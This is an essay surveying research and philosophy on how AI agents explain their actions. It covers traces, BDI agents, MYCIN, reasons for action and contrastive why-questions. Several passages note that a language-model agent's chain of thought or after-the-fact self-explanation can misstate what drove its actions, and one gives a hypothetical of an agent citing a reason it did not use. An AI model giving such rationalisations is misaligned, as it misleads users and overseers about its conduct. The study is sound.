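# How AI agents should explain their actions: what an explanation contains and how it depends on who asks

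## What it means for an agent to explain itself

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or stops. Some agents are robots or characters in a simulation. Most current ones are programs built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text, and they act by calling software tools such as a search engine, a calculator or an airline's booking system. People who use an agent, run it or are affected by its actions sometimes want to know why it did what it did. For example, if a traveller asks an agent to move her flight by a day and it cancels the old ticket before finding a new seat, she and the engineer who maintains the agent will both ask why, but for different reasons.

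Before agents of this sort existed, some early expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules, explained a conclusion by replaying the chain of reasoning behind it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that the first explanations from agents were similarly bare reasoning traces, written as if only the designer would read them. They think such traces suit debugging better than other uses.

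### Traces, requests and askers

The execution trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, tool calls, observations and written reasoning. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in language-model agents, defines it as a chronological record in which each step contains the action, the resulting observation and, if available, the agent's reasoning. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds instructions, retrieved documents, memory reads and writes, and messages to other agents. How much of this a trace contains depends on what the software logs, so two agents that behave alike can leave very different records.

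A trace alone does not explain an agent's actions. It may be too long. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) found that a trace and the instructions for summarising it could together exceed 250,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A trace also lists events without showing which ones were reasons for an action. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false entry in memory can cause an action without supporting it. A correct final answer does not show which evidence the agent relied on either.

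An explanation request is a question about why an agent acted, failed to act, or would act in some way. The asker puts it to the agent or to the people who run it, and the explanation has to serve the asker. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives three cases: a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the way, and a commander whose robot has dropped a high-priority goal for another. The commander may want a justification, which is an account of why the switch was right rather than why it happened. Requests about inaction are just as ordinary. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) describes a robot by Briggs and Scheutz that told people why it could not carry out a task, with reasons such as a lack of knowledge or physical ability.

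### Why a run is harder to explain than a prediction

Most research on explaining machine learning has dealt with single predictions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes this case as y = f(x), where a fixed mapping f turns an input x into an output y, and an explanation concerns that one pair. Its example is a program that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. Two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, score each word by how far it pushed the output towards or away from IT; "software" pushes towards it and "accounting" away. These scores can be fairly stable. When the researchers perturbed the inputs, the new ranking of words had a correlation with the original of 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean an identical order.

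Chaduvula and colleagues write an agent's run as a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o the observation it receives. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. The traveller's question then becomes why the agent took this action at this point, given what it had seen and stored and what else it could have done. *When to Intervene?* models the agent as drawing its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the entire trace so far. A bad cancellation at step twelve may therefore result from a date the agent misread at step three, and may look sensible to anyone who inspects step twelve alone.

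Chaduvula and colleagues looked for such faults in 50 airline customer service tasks and 33 web research tasks. A language model judged each trace without being told the outcome, marking whether the run had broken any of six rules, such as tracking the state of the task consistently or choosing the right tool. In the airline tasks, it found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. The paper's abstract gives this drop of 36 percentage points as 49%, which is the relative decrease.

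These figures are only suggestive. They are correlations based on one model's judgement, and the percentages match only a split of 31 successful runs and 19 failed ones, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22. The web tasks add little evidence because only two runs succeeded.

The same researchers also tried to apply the older methods to agents. They reduced each airline run to its six marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. This produced a plausible ranking of which kinds of fault matter over many runs, with fidelity to the user's intent first and state tracking second. It could not show where a particular booking went wrong, because the six marks contain no information about individual steps. The experiment leaves open whether attribution scores could help explain a single step. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that they can, provided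 the analyst also knows which actions were available and what state the agent was in.

### Explainable agency

Langley and colleagues had described the problem for extended activity nine years earlier, in a two-page proposal that named it explainable agency. Langley's later one-line definition is that a system has this ability if it can give, on request, the reasons for its activities. The 2017 version is more exact. It starts from an agent with a complex set of objectives that demand activity over time, and with background knowledge of the categories, relations and activities that bear on them. The agent must then produce three things:

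- records of the decisions it makes while it generates, executes and monitors its plans;
- summary reports of its mental and physical activities, in terms that people can follow;
- understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

The model case is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission with little or no human contact, then summarizes it and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. Langley and colleagues consider this far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does. They offer no experiment to support the claim, but it is easy to believe because the robot must find the relevant moment in a long history.

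They hold that explainable agency requires four abilities. The agent must explain its planning decisions, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. It must report which actions it executed, at whatever level of abstraction the occasion requires, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans. It must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and on request it should propose actions that look better in hindsight or describe what it would have done in other circumstances. Finally, it must explain all this using beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever formalism it uses internally. These concepts often form hierarchies, so the agent can give a short answer first and add detail if the asker wants it.

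They argue that an agent needs three elements to have these abilities. First, it needs content that supports explanation, which includes terms for states and actions that people understand and a notation for the choices that came up, the selections it made and the criteria it applied. Second, it needs an episodic memory, a store of what happened on particular occasions, which holds the options and values it considered in planning, the course of execution, and any anomaly that led it to revise the plan. Third, it needs to be able to interpret a question, perhaps after asking what the person meant, then retrieve the matching part of that memory and report it in terms the person can understand. Langley later recast this as four tasks, which are to generate, store, retrieve and communicate explanatory content, and added that an answer should include no more detail than needed to convey the reasons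 for the decision.

All this was a research programme, and in 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. The nearest were military simulation agents by Johnson (1994) and by van Lent and colleagues (2004), which recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what they would have done otherwise. But those agents reacted according to stored knowledge and did not make their own plans, and they could not state why one activity was preferable to another. Langley and colleagues suggested judging future systems by how people rate the answers and how much they trust the agent, and more objectively by whether people who have talked with an agent can predict what it will do next.

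Langley's definition concerns what the agent can provide, whereas Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic. By their definition, the same output may explain a decision to one person but not to another. They distinguish regular users, expert users and parties outside the system.

### Agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

Research on explanation has developed around two very different kinds of agent. The older kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose designers use those three words as names for data structures. Beliefs hold the agent's information about the world, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of affairs it aims at, and intentions are the aims or plans it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which the program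 updates its beliefs from what it perceives, generates desires based on its beliefs and current intentions, discards the unrealistic desires, and keeps the rest as intentions, for which it typically selects a plan. The plans usually come from a library. For instance, the robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) consists of its current beliefs, its goals and a set of plan templates, and when an event occurs, it looks for a template that fits.

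An explanation of such an agent's action can come from the structures that produced it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a log records the agent's mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from it when someone requests an explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an example. An agent whose goal is to get coffee can get it from the kitchen if it has a staff card, from the office of its colleague Ann if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. It fetches its card and goes to the kitchen. When someone asks why it fetched the card, the program uses the log and a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals and the ways of reaching each, to produce an answer. The answer includes the goal of getting coffee from the kitchen, the belief that Ann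 was out, and a preference for the kitchen over the shop.

Even if Ann was at her desk, the answer is still a true account of the agent, because the agent ruled out her office based on its mistaken belief. However, designers must write the beliefs, goals and plans in a form a program can search, and the agent can only give reasons that this vocabulary contains.

### Agents built on language models

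*When to Intervene?* describes the newer kind of agent as a system that uses a language model for reasoning and planning, and tools or interfaces to carry out its actions. The user gives the goal as text. The model produces more text, some of which the surrounding software treats as a command to a tool, and the tool's output is added to the text from which the model produces its next step. Such a system may have no stored beliefs or preferences that a program could look up afterwards. Explanations of its actions then have to come from elsewhere, and researchers have tried several sources.

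The most obvious source of an explanation is the model's own words. Many agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Anyone can also ask the model for a self-explanation after the run, which the model writes when asked rather than retrieving it from a record. Even the chain of thought is a self-report, as Chaduvula and colleagues stress, and it can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or changes to memory strongly affect later decisions.

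A separate program can instead build the explanation from the trace. Vineis and colleagues break the user's goal into small requirements and record, at each step, which requirements the agent acted as if it had met and what evidence it had for doing so. A language model then puts this report into prose. On 32 hand-annotated traces, the reports scored 0.816 out of 1 for faithfulness, here meaning agreement with the trace, not with the model's internal computation. The same language model scored 0.061 when told to fill in the whole report at once.

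Part of that gap comes from strict marking, which counted any discrepancy in an entry as an error. The model was also a light one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Plain prose summaries did better, but human raters still rejected 46% of them as unfaithful to the trace. The method can explain only what the software logged, and its score fell to 0.644 on eight traces that consisted mainly of reasoning and showed no explicit tool calls.

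Experiments on the model are another source of explanations. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) presents a method that tracks how likelihoods shift during a run to find the steps that mattered to an action, then perturbs the text of those steps to isolate the sentences behind it. The method applies attribution, the older approach to explaining single predictions, to an action within a run, and it works whether or not the run failed. It produces a list of influential passages, which someone still has to turn into a reason.

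Langley would probably not have accepted most of this. In 2019 he argued that plausible rationalisations after the fact should not count as explanations, that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, and that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". Language-model agents are nonetheless now the dominant kind, and their traces supply only part of the episodic memory he and his colleagues asked for. Wang and colleagues' inventory covers what an agent read, did and concluded, but not the options it considered and rejected.

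People who design or evaluate an agent's explanations have to decide what the agent should tell each asker and whether the explanation is true. Truth is comparatively easy to check for a BDI agent, because its explanations come from the same record it used to act. The main task is then to choose which parts of that record to give a particular asker. An agent built on a language model may give an explanation that is fluent and suits the asker but is still false.

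## Explaining an action and justifying it

Suppose the traveller asks for the reason her agent cancelled the old ticket before it found a new seat. "The airline does not allow two bookings for one passenger" would justify the cancellation if the airline has such a rule. "The agent misread the date" explains the cancellation without justifying it. People use "reason" for both, so an answer can be true and still give her the wrong idea of what happened.

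### Three senses of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the questions they answer. A normative reason favours an action, though other reasons may outweigh it. For example, you have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent (for philosophers, usually a person) acts on. An explanatory reason accounts for the action, whether or not it favoured the action or guided the agent. Justifying an action therefore requires citing normative reasons, but explaining it does not.

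Sometimes the same fact justifies an action, motivates the person who takes it and explains why they took it. If a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, that fact does all three. In the encyclopedia's next example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit explains the tax but does not justify it. The reduction in obesity could still justify the tax, but it played no part in her choice. If she gave it as her reason, her claim about the tax would be true, but she would be misdescribing her decision.

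An AI agent's answer can go wrong in the same way. For example, an agent might book a hotel because it came first in the search results, and later explain the choice by saying that the hotel is close to the station. That is true and a good reason to book the hotel, but the agent did not use it. A user who checks the map will find the answer correct but learn nothing about how the agent chooses hotels. Experiments would have to measure how often language models rationalise like this.

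Actions based on false beliefs separate the senses differently. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so even if infidelity could favour murder, nothing favours this killing. Her supposed infidelity moves Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent is in a similar position when it wrongly believes that Ann is out. If a program omits the words "the agent believed" from a correct explanation, the explanation falsely states that Ann is out.

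Philosophers disagree about what to call Othello's reason. Some hold that he acts on a false proposition, and others that he has only an apparent reason. The practical lesson for explanations is the same on either view.

Some explanatory reasons never enter the agent's deliberation. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away. If he keeps oversleeping, however, that could be his reason for seeing a doctor. Likewise, an expired password may explain why an agent failed to book a flight, but the agent acted on that fact only if it registered the failure and changed its plan.

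An explanation can be incomplete even if it gives a good reason that did move the agent. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, someone runs into a burning house to help a trapped child escape, but only because he expects praise and a reward. He does the right thing, and the child's danger is part of his reasoning, but he deserves less credit than he would if he cared about the child. His motive also matters for predicting what he will do, because he may stay outside next time if nobody is watching.

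### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

Early expert systems gave true explanations that justified very little. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would establish it and asking the physician for any facts those rules needed. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, the explanations began with a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The team realised that the same rule in English would give a physician "a partial justification of the question", and wrote a translator.

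When MYCIN asked for a fact, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing WHY again showed the goal that rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion or would use to try to reach one. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected physicians to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. They did not think a program had to imitate human reasoning to explain its actions.

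MYCIN's answers described its reasoning correctly because they displayed the rules it had used. But a physician who doubted a rule got little help from seeing it again. One rule recommended combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside but omitted the reason, that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Swartout (1981) described the general problem in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*. Translating a program's code or execution trace into English can show what the program did, but not why that was reasonable, unless a programmer has already written the justification as fixed text.

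William Clancey ran into the same gap soon after he joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that by April he had written an essay asking why one simple rule, about giving tetracycline to children under seven, was so hard to understand. Tetracycline can permanently discolour developing teeth, and a reader who does not know this will find the age limit arbitrary.

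People also need to know the reason for a rule to judge when to break it. Clancey later tried to turn MYCIN's rules into teaching material with a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he observed that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. A physician who knows that the age limit exists to prevent stained teeth can decide that a dangerous infection justifies that risk. Someone who knows only the age limit cannot make that judgement.

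Swartout's system XPLAIN saved the justifications for a program's advice while the program was being built. XPLAIN grew out of work on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusted doses of a heart drug. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a chapter by Swartout, reports that the Advisor already performed very well. In XPLAIN, a medical expert supplied knowledge to a "Writer" program, which produced the advice program and recorded its decisions as it did so. XPLAIN drew its explanations from that record. High blood calcium, for instance, calls for a smaller dose because it makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also provoke. An advice program can reduce the dose correctly without containing that reason.

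In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of such records as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he regarded them as design rationales, which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it but do not prove that the rule is correct. In the philosophers' terms, a design rationale gives the designers' motivating reasons, and whether those were good reasons depends on the medical facts.

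### Agents that follow norms and cite them

XPLAIN's justifications concerned medical facts, but people often defend their actions by appealing to laws, customs or morals. Langley gives the example of a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on a pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that saving it took priority over traffic law and politeness.

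Langley wants agents that can do the same. An agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. Designers might encode a norm as a rule about what to do or as a numerical value attached to outcomes. The agent would need to weigh norms when they conflict, and it would also include the norms in the record of decisions it uses to answer questions. If asked why it took the long way round, it could then answer that it was avoiding a neighbour's lawn.

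Langley also hypothesizes that any agent able to explain its decisions and follow norms will be able to justify its behaviour without any additional mechanism. An agent can treat norms as additional goals, he reasons, so it can explain following them in the same way it explains pursuing its other goals. He stresses that this does not follow from his definitions, because norms may differ from goals in ways that require other kinds of explanation. To test the hypothesis, he proposes adding each ability separately to an existing agent, merging them, and checking in a driving simulator whether the combined system gives acceptable answers. The 2019 paper does not report such an experiment.

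"Justified" means less here than it does in philosophy. The driver could meet Langley's standard even if his friend only had indigestion, and an agent could meet it by following a society's bad norms. But Langley also rejects rationalisation after the fact, so a norm that the agent cites must have contributed to its decision, a requirement that the corrupt Chancellor's talk of child obesity would fail.

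In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built a similar small agent that schedules monthly shifts for hospital nurses under twenty policies. One forbids understaffing, another requires a nurse's two weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other eighteen protect individual nurses' preferences. The agent can break a policy, but doing so adds penalty points, and it searches for the schedule with the lowest total. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus the number of missing nurses, so a shift that needs three nurses but has only one adds seven. Splitting a nurse's days off or overriding a preference adds three.

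The program answers a question by forbidding what the agent did and running the search again. Merhout and Inclezan ask, for example, why a nurse called Zelda had Saturday 3 February 2024 off. The program rules out that day off, finds that the new schedule incurs a three-point penalty, and traces the penalty to the policy that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday. It then reports that any schedule without that day off would violate a policy, and names that one. This is an explanation because the policy helped determine the schedule. It also justifies the schedule to anyone who agrees that the hospital should respect nurses' preferences.

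A question about Howard, who has no preferences, produces a weaker answer. When the program forces him onto the day shift on 8 February, it moves Yanni, who prefers days, to the night shift. There are too many possible schedules to search them all, so the program stops after five seconds without a new one and uses the latest it has found. The program still outputs the claim that every possible schedule would break some policy, which an unfinished search cannot establish. The output includes a note that other schedules might break different policies, and Merhout and Inclezan acknowledge that the choice of Yanni's preference was arbitrary.

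The program also cannot explain why a preference is worth three points when understaffing carries a penalty of at least six. Its designers can, because they judged understaffing to be a greater threat to the hospital's operations. That judgement appears in their paper but not in the agent's answers, just as the fact about teeth was missing from MYCIN's rule. The designers showed both explanations to 12 people, and nine found each one clear at first reading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's. The designers surveyed them about clarity and detail, but not about whether the schedules were fair.

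### How people explain intentional action

People also explain one another's actions in terms of goals, beliefs and norms. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle merges from the left. The self-driving car brakes to a halt, though it could have slowed gently or kept going and expected the other driver to yield. An onlooker might well say the car stopped because it wanted to avoid a crash.

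The psychologist Bertram Malle developed the fullest account of such explanations, which he set out in a book in 2004. In his account, people first judge whether behaviour was intentional. If it was not, they simply cite causes, such as ice on the road. If it was, they have three kinds of explanation to choose from:

- Reasons are the beliefs, desires and values in light of which the agent acted, for example that the car expected the other driver not to yield.
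- The causal history of reasons is the background that produced them, such as culture, personality or unconscious motives. For the car, this might be a design that puts heavy weight on avoiding risk.
- Enabling factors account for the success of the action and not for the choice of it, for example that the car had good brakes.

The distinction between reasons and their causal history is useful for explaining what machines do. If a route planner always minimises cost, "this road was cheaper" describes a standing disposition, much as "he is careful with money" describes a person. The three-point penalty in the nurse scheduler is also causal history, because it affects every decision the agent makes about nurses' preferences.

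Malle and Joshua Knobe found that before people call an act intentional, they look for skill and awareness of what one is doing, as well as the right beliefs and desires. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* illustrates the need for skill with a beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye, hits it once and then misses twice, so the hit looks like luck. It also cites Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an act is intentional only under some descriptions. Someone who knocks over a cup while reaching for a book meant only to reach for the book. Similarly, the travel agent may have meant to cancel a ticket but not to leave the traveller stranded. She can ask for its reasons for cancelling, but the fact that she now has no seat needs a causal explanation.

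Malle and Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people deal with robots, argued in 2017 that autonomous systems should explain themselves in these everyday terms. According to Bridewell, they reasoned that people need such explanations to judge accurately how far to trust a system. They later found that people use the same concepts to explain what robots do.

*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) supports the claim about what people prefer. Researchers asked 54 people to explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 scenarios, and 382 people rated explanations of this kind. The raters considered explanations that cited a purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened otherwise. The more an explanation seemed to cite a purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it, whether a person or a machine was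 driving. Merhout and Inclezan might therefore get higher ratings if their program began with the agent's aim instead of the alternative schedule. But these ratings measure how good an explanation seems to its audience, and the car may not have had the purpose it cites.

### Whether an AI agent has reasons

People's willingness to see motives is weak evidence that the motives exist. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may therefore feel natural even when the motive it describes does not exist.

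Bridewell makes a version of this objection about AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. People describe AlphaGo as wanting to win and as placing stones where it believes they will help most, but he thinks nothing in its structure corresponds to a desire or a belief. He does not want people to stop talking this way, because Lee could not have predicted the program's moves from its code and had to ask what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do. But when such language serves as an explanation, readers have to guess how literally to take it. Bridewell thinks that even BDI agents have beliefs and intentions only in a thinner sense than people do. If you know that a person plans to go to the bakery, you can predict what she will notice and care about on the way, but you may not be able to do the same for a BDI agent with that plan.

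The dispute is partly about what it takes to have a reason. Sandis asks whether robots can act in light of considerations they take to favour their actions. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason requires this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. By contrast, Warren Quinn describes a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing good in doing so. He does not seem to act for a reason, and neither does a program that responds to a signal with a fixed output.

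Philosophers also differ over what a belief is. For Gilbert Ryle, saying that someone has a belief describes how she is disposed to behave and assumes nothing about what goes on inside her. Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that a belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it. A language-model agent might have beliefs on Ryle's view if it behaves consistently enough, but on Davidson's, someone would also need to find states inside it that cause its actions. Davidson's view is the better guide for explaining what happened in a particular run, because an agent can behave just as if it held a belief that had no influence on that run.

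Defenders of belief-and-goal language can accept this and reply that such terms may correctly summarise a mechanism. A route planner's code may contain only numbers, but "it was trying to save money" is true of it if different prices would have led it to a different route. Bridewell's example arguably supports him less than he suggests, since AlphaGo chose moves using estimates of its chances of winning from a position. "It was trying to win" summarises that process, while "it wanted to surprise Lee" adds a motive that the process gives no evidence for.

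Heider's work suggests a way to test such summaries. Someone whose route to a goal is blocked will look for another. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at a barrier. An investigator can therefore block an agent's usual route, or change the facts it supposedly acts on, and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

De Graaf and Malle's premise about people holds for agents of every kind, because it concerns the audience. Whether the explanation describes the agent correctly has to be established separately for each design. This is easiest for BDI agents, because their stored goals and beliefs cause them to select a plan. Citing those goals and beliefs doesn't invent motives, as long as nobody reads human feelings into the words. The nurse scheduler has explicit policies and penalties, so "it was protecting Yanni's preference"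 is a fair summary when the search supports it, though its "beliefs" are only the facts its programmers gave it.

With language-model agents, the answer can differ between parts of an explanation. The traveller's request is in the text the model received, and if changing it changes what the agent does, that is good evidence that the agent was trying to move her flight. The claim that the agent "believed that there were plenty of seats" needs separate evidence, such as a search result in the trace and a test showing that the agent would have waited if the result had been different. The model's own statement that it believed this is not enough, because the model may have produced that statement only when asked.

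## What a why-question asks for

An explanation can truthfully give a reason that moved the agent and still miss what the asker wanted to know. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), illustrates this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a poor answer to the second, since another fruit would have fed him just as well.

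On this view, "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?" P is what happened, and Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not happen. Askers often leave the foil unstated because the context makes it obvious. Van Fraassen allows several alternatives at once and calls the set a contrast class.

### The Difference Condition

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of those has its own causes, so nobody could recite the whole history. A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), which narrows the request to the parts of the history that would not also have led to the foil. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him.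 His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a counterexample to this account. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It would still pass Lewis's test, because an invitation to Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton's Difference Condition rules out such cases by requiring that an explanation of why P rather than Q cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. An Oxford invitation would correspond to the Monash one, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford sent none. The condition is modeled on John Stuart Mill's method of difference,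 in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one.

By this condition, a single action can need two different explanations. Suppose the travel agent cancelled the old ticket first because the airline forbids two bookings for one passenger and because the agent's instructions didn't tell it to find a seat before cancelling. The traveller remembers that when the same agent moved a flight with a different airline last month, it found a seat first. The engineer is thinking of a colleague's agent, which dealt with this airline yesterday and found a seat first.

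| | Today's run | Last month's run | Colleague's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline forbids two bookings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instructions say to find a seat first | No | No | Yes |
| Agent found a seat before cancelling | No | Yes | Yes |

The airline's rule answers the traveller's question. The missing instruction doesn't, because the agent also lacked it last month. It does answer the engineer's question, and the engineer would learn nothing from the rule because it applied to both agents. Winikoff's program for explaining BDI agents filters their stored reasons in a similar way.

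A missing instruction is an odd cause, since the agent also lacked countless other instructions. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, use an amended version of the Difference Condition to decide which omissions explain an event. The missing instruction stands out here because the colleague's agent had it.

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. Two cases seldom differ in only one way, and he has no rule for handling several differences, especially when they work against each other. The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. It is harder to apply to a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because there is no second thermometer in which it fell.

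### Whether a short answer is enough

If why-questions are contrastive, there is a simple argument for short answers. People ask why when something surprises them, which means they expected something else, called the foil. Citing what made the difference between the foil and what happened removes the surprise, so they do not need a complete list of causes. Each step can be disputed.

Surprise is a common source of foils, but not the only one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) takes up the theory of Peter Gärdenfors, who held that a fact needs explaining when a person previously thought it improbable. That fits the traveller, but not an examiner who already knows the answer or an auditor who checks every tenth refund. The auditor can still ask why the agent approved a refund rather than refusing it, but that foil comes from the company's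 policy, not from surprise.

David-Hillel Ruben doubted that contrast is essential to explanation. He argued that "P rather than Q" can be rewritten as "P and not Q", an ordinary fact that needs no special theory. But a full answer to the rewritten question would have to include why the agent was changing the booking at all, which the traveller already knows because she told it to.

Lewis gives a better reason to keep plain why-questions. A chance event has causes, so people can explain it, but they cannot explain why it happened rather than another possible outcome of the same process, because the history would have been identical either way. He thinks this holds however likely each outcome was. This matters for language-model agents, which often pick their next words partly at random. If, given exactly the same text, the traveller's agent could have looked for a seat instead of cancelling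 first, nothing explains why it did one rather than the other in this run. The engineer can still explain what made cancelling first likely, and should add that a rerun might go differently.

Some askers have no foil in mind. A person who has never used a booking agent may not know what order to expect and may simply be baffled. Lipton's account of foils shows why such a question is hard to answer. To answer "Why did Johnson win the race?", we have to consider what would have been different beforehand if he had lost, and there are too many ways he could have lost. Asking "Why Johnson rather than Christie?" narrows the possibilities and excludes everything the two runners have in common. Without a foil, the explainer has to guess one, ask for one, or describe in general terms what the agent was trying to do.

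The foil alone may not settle the answer. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is a helpful answer if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, but an impudent one if he wants to know whether they are expecting guests. The foil in both situations is that the light is off, but the father wants a different kind of cause in each. Van Fraassen therefore makes explanation depend on the asker's interests as well as on the contrast class. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that unless he restricts which interests count, anything could explain anything.

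One such restriction is that the explainer must cite a real cause. This also addresses a weakness in the idea that explaining means removing surprise. Harding and colleagues recall Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew very little biology might be less surprised by the outcome after hearing about the pills, but the pills did not cause it.

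The last objection is that investigators may want the full history. Lipton replies with the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things that also make the engine run, and removing one of them might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more useful for repairing it. This is a good point about diagnosis, but an investigator often doesn't know which comparison will expose the fault until she has looked through the record. Lewis compares explanatory information to shipwrecked treasure scattered over the sea floor, where each coin is worth having and is also a clue to where others may be. The traveller may be satisfied with one piece of information, but the investigator needs access to the whole record, so the argument for short answers holds only for people who have a particular contrast in mind.

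### How people select causes

The Difference Condition often leaves several candidate answers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2018) imagines a program that identifies arthropods in photographs. When asked why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, the program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. According to Miller's table of features, spiders also differ from beetles in having no wings, no compound eyes and a different number of eyes. The program could have cited any of these differences, but not the lack of a stinger, because beetles don't have one either.

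Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and drew four conclusions for AI researchers. Explanations are contrastive. People select one or two causes from many, with certain biases. Explanations are social, because explainers adapt them to what they think the listener believes. Finally, citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. "Agents like this usually cancel first" would not satisfy the traveller unless someone also told her why. Miller states this last conclusion cautiously ("probabilities probably don't matter") and adds that the truth and likelihood of an explanation do matter.

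The research he reviews describes several criteria people use to select causes, including abnormality. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but people normally cite the spark because oxygen is nearly always there. In a laboratory that excludes oxygen, they would cite an oxygen leak. Likewise, if the airline's seat search is usually available but failed today, the failure is natural to mention. An engineer who sees that failure every day might look for another cause.

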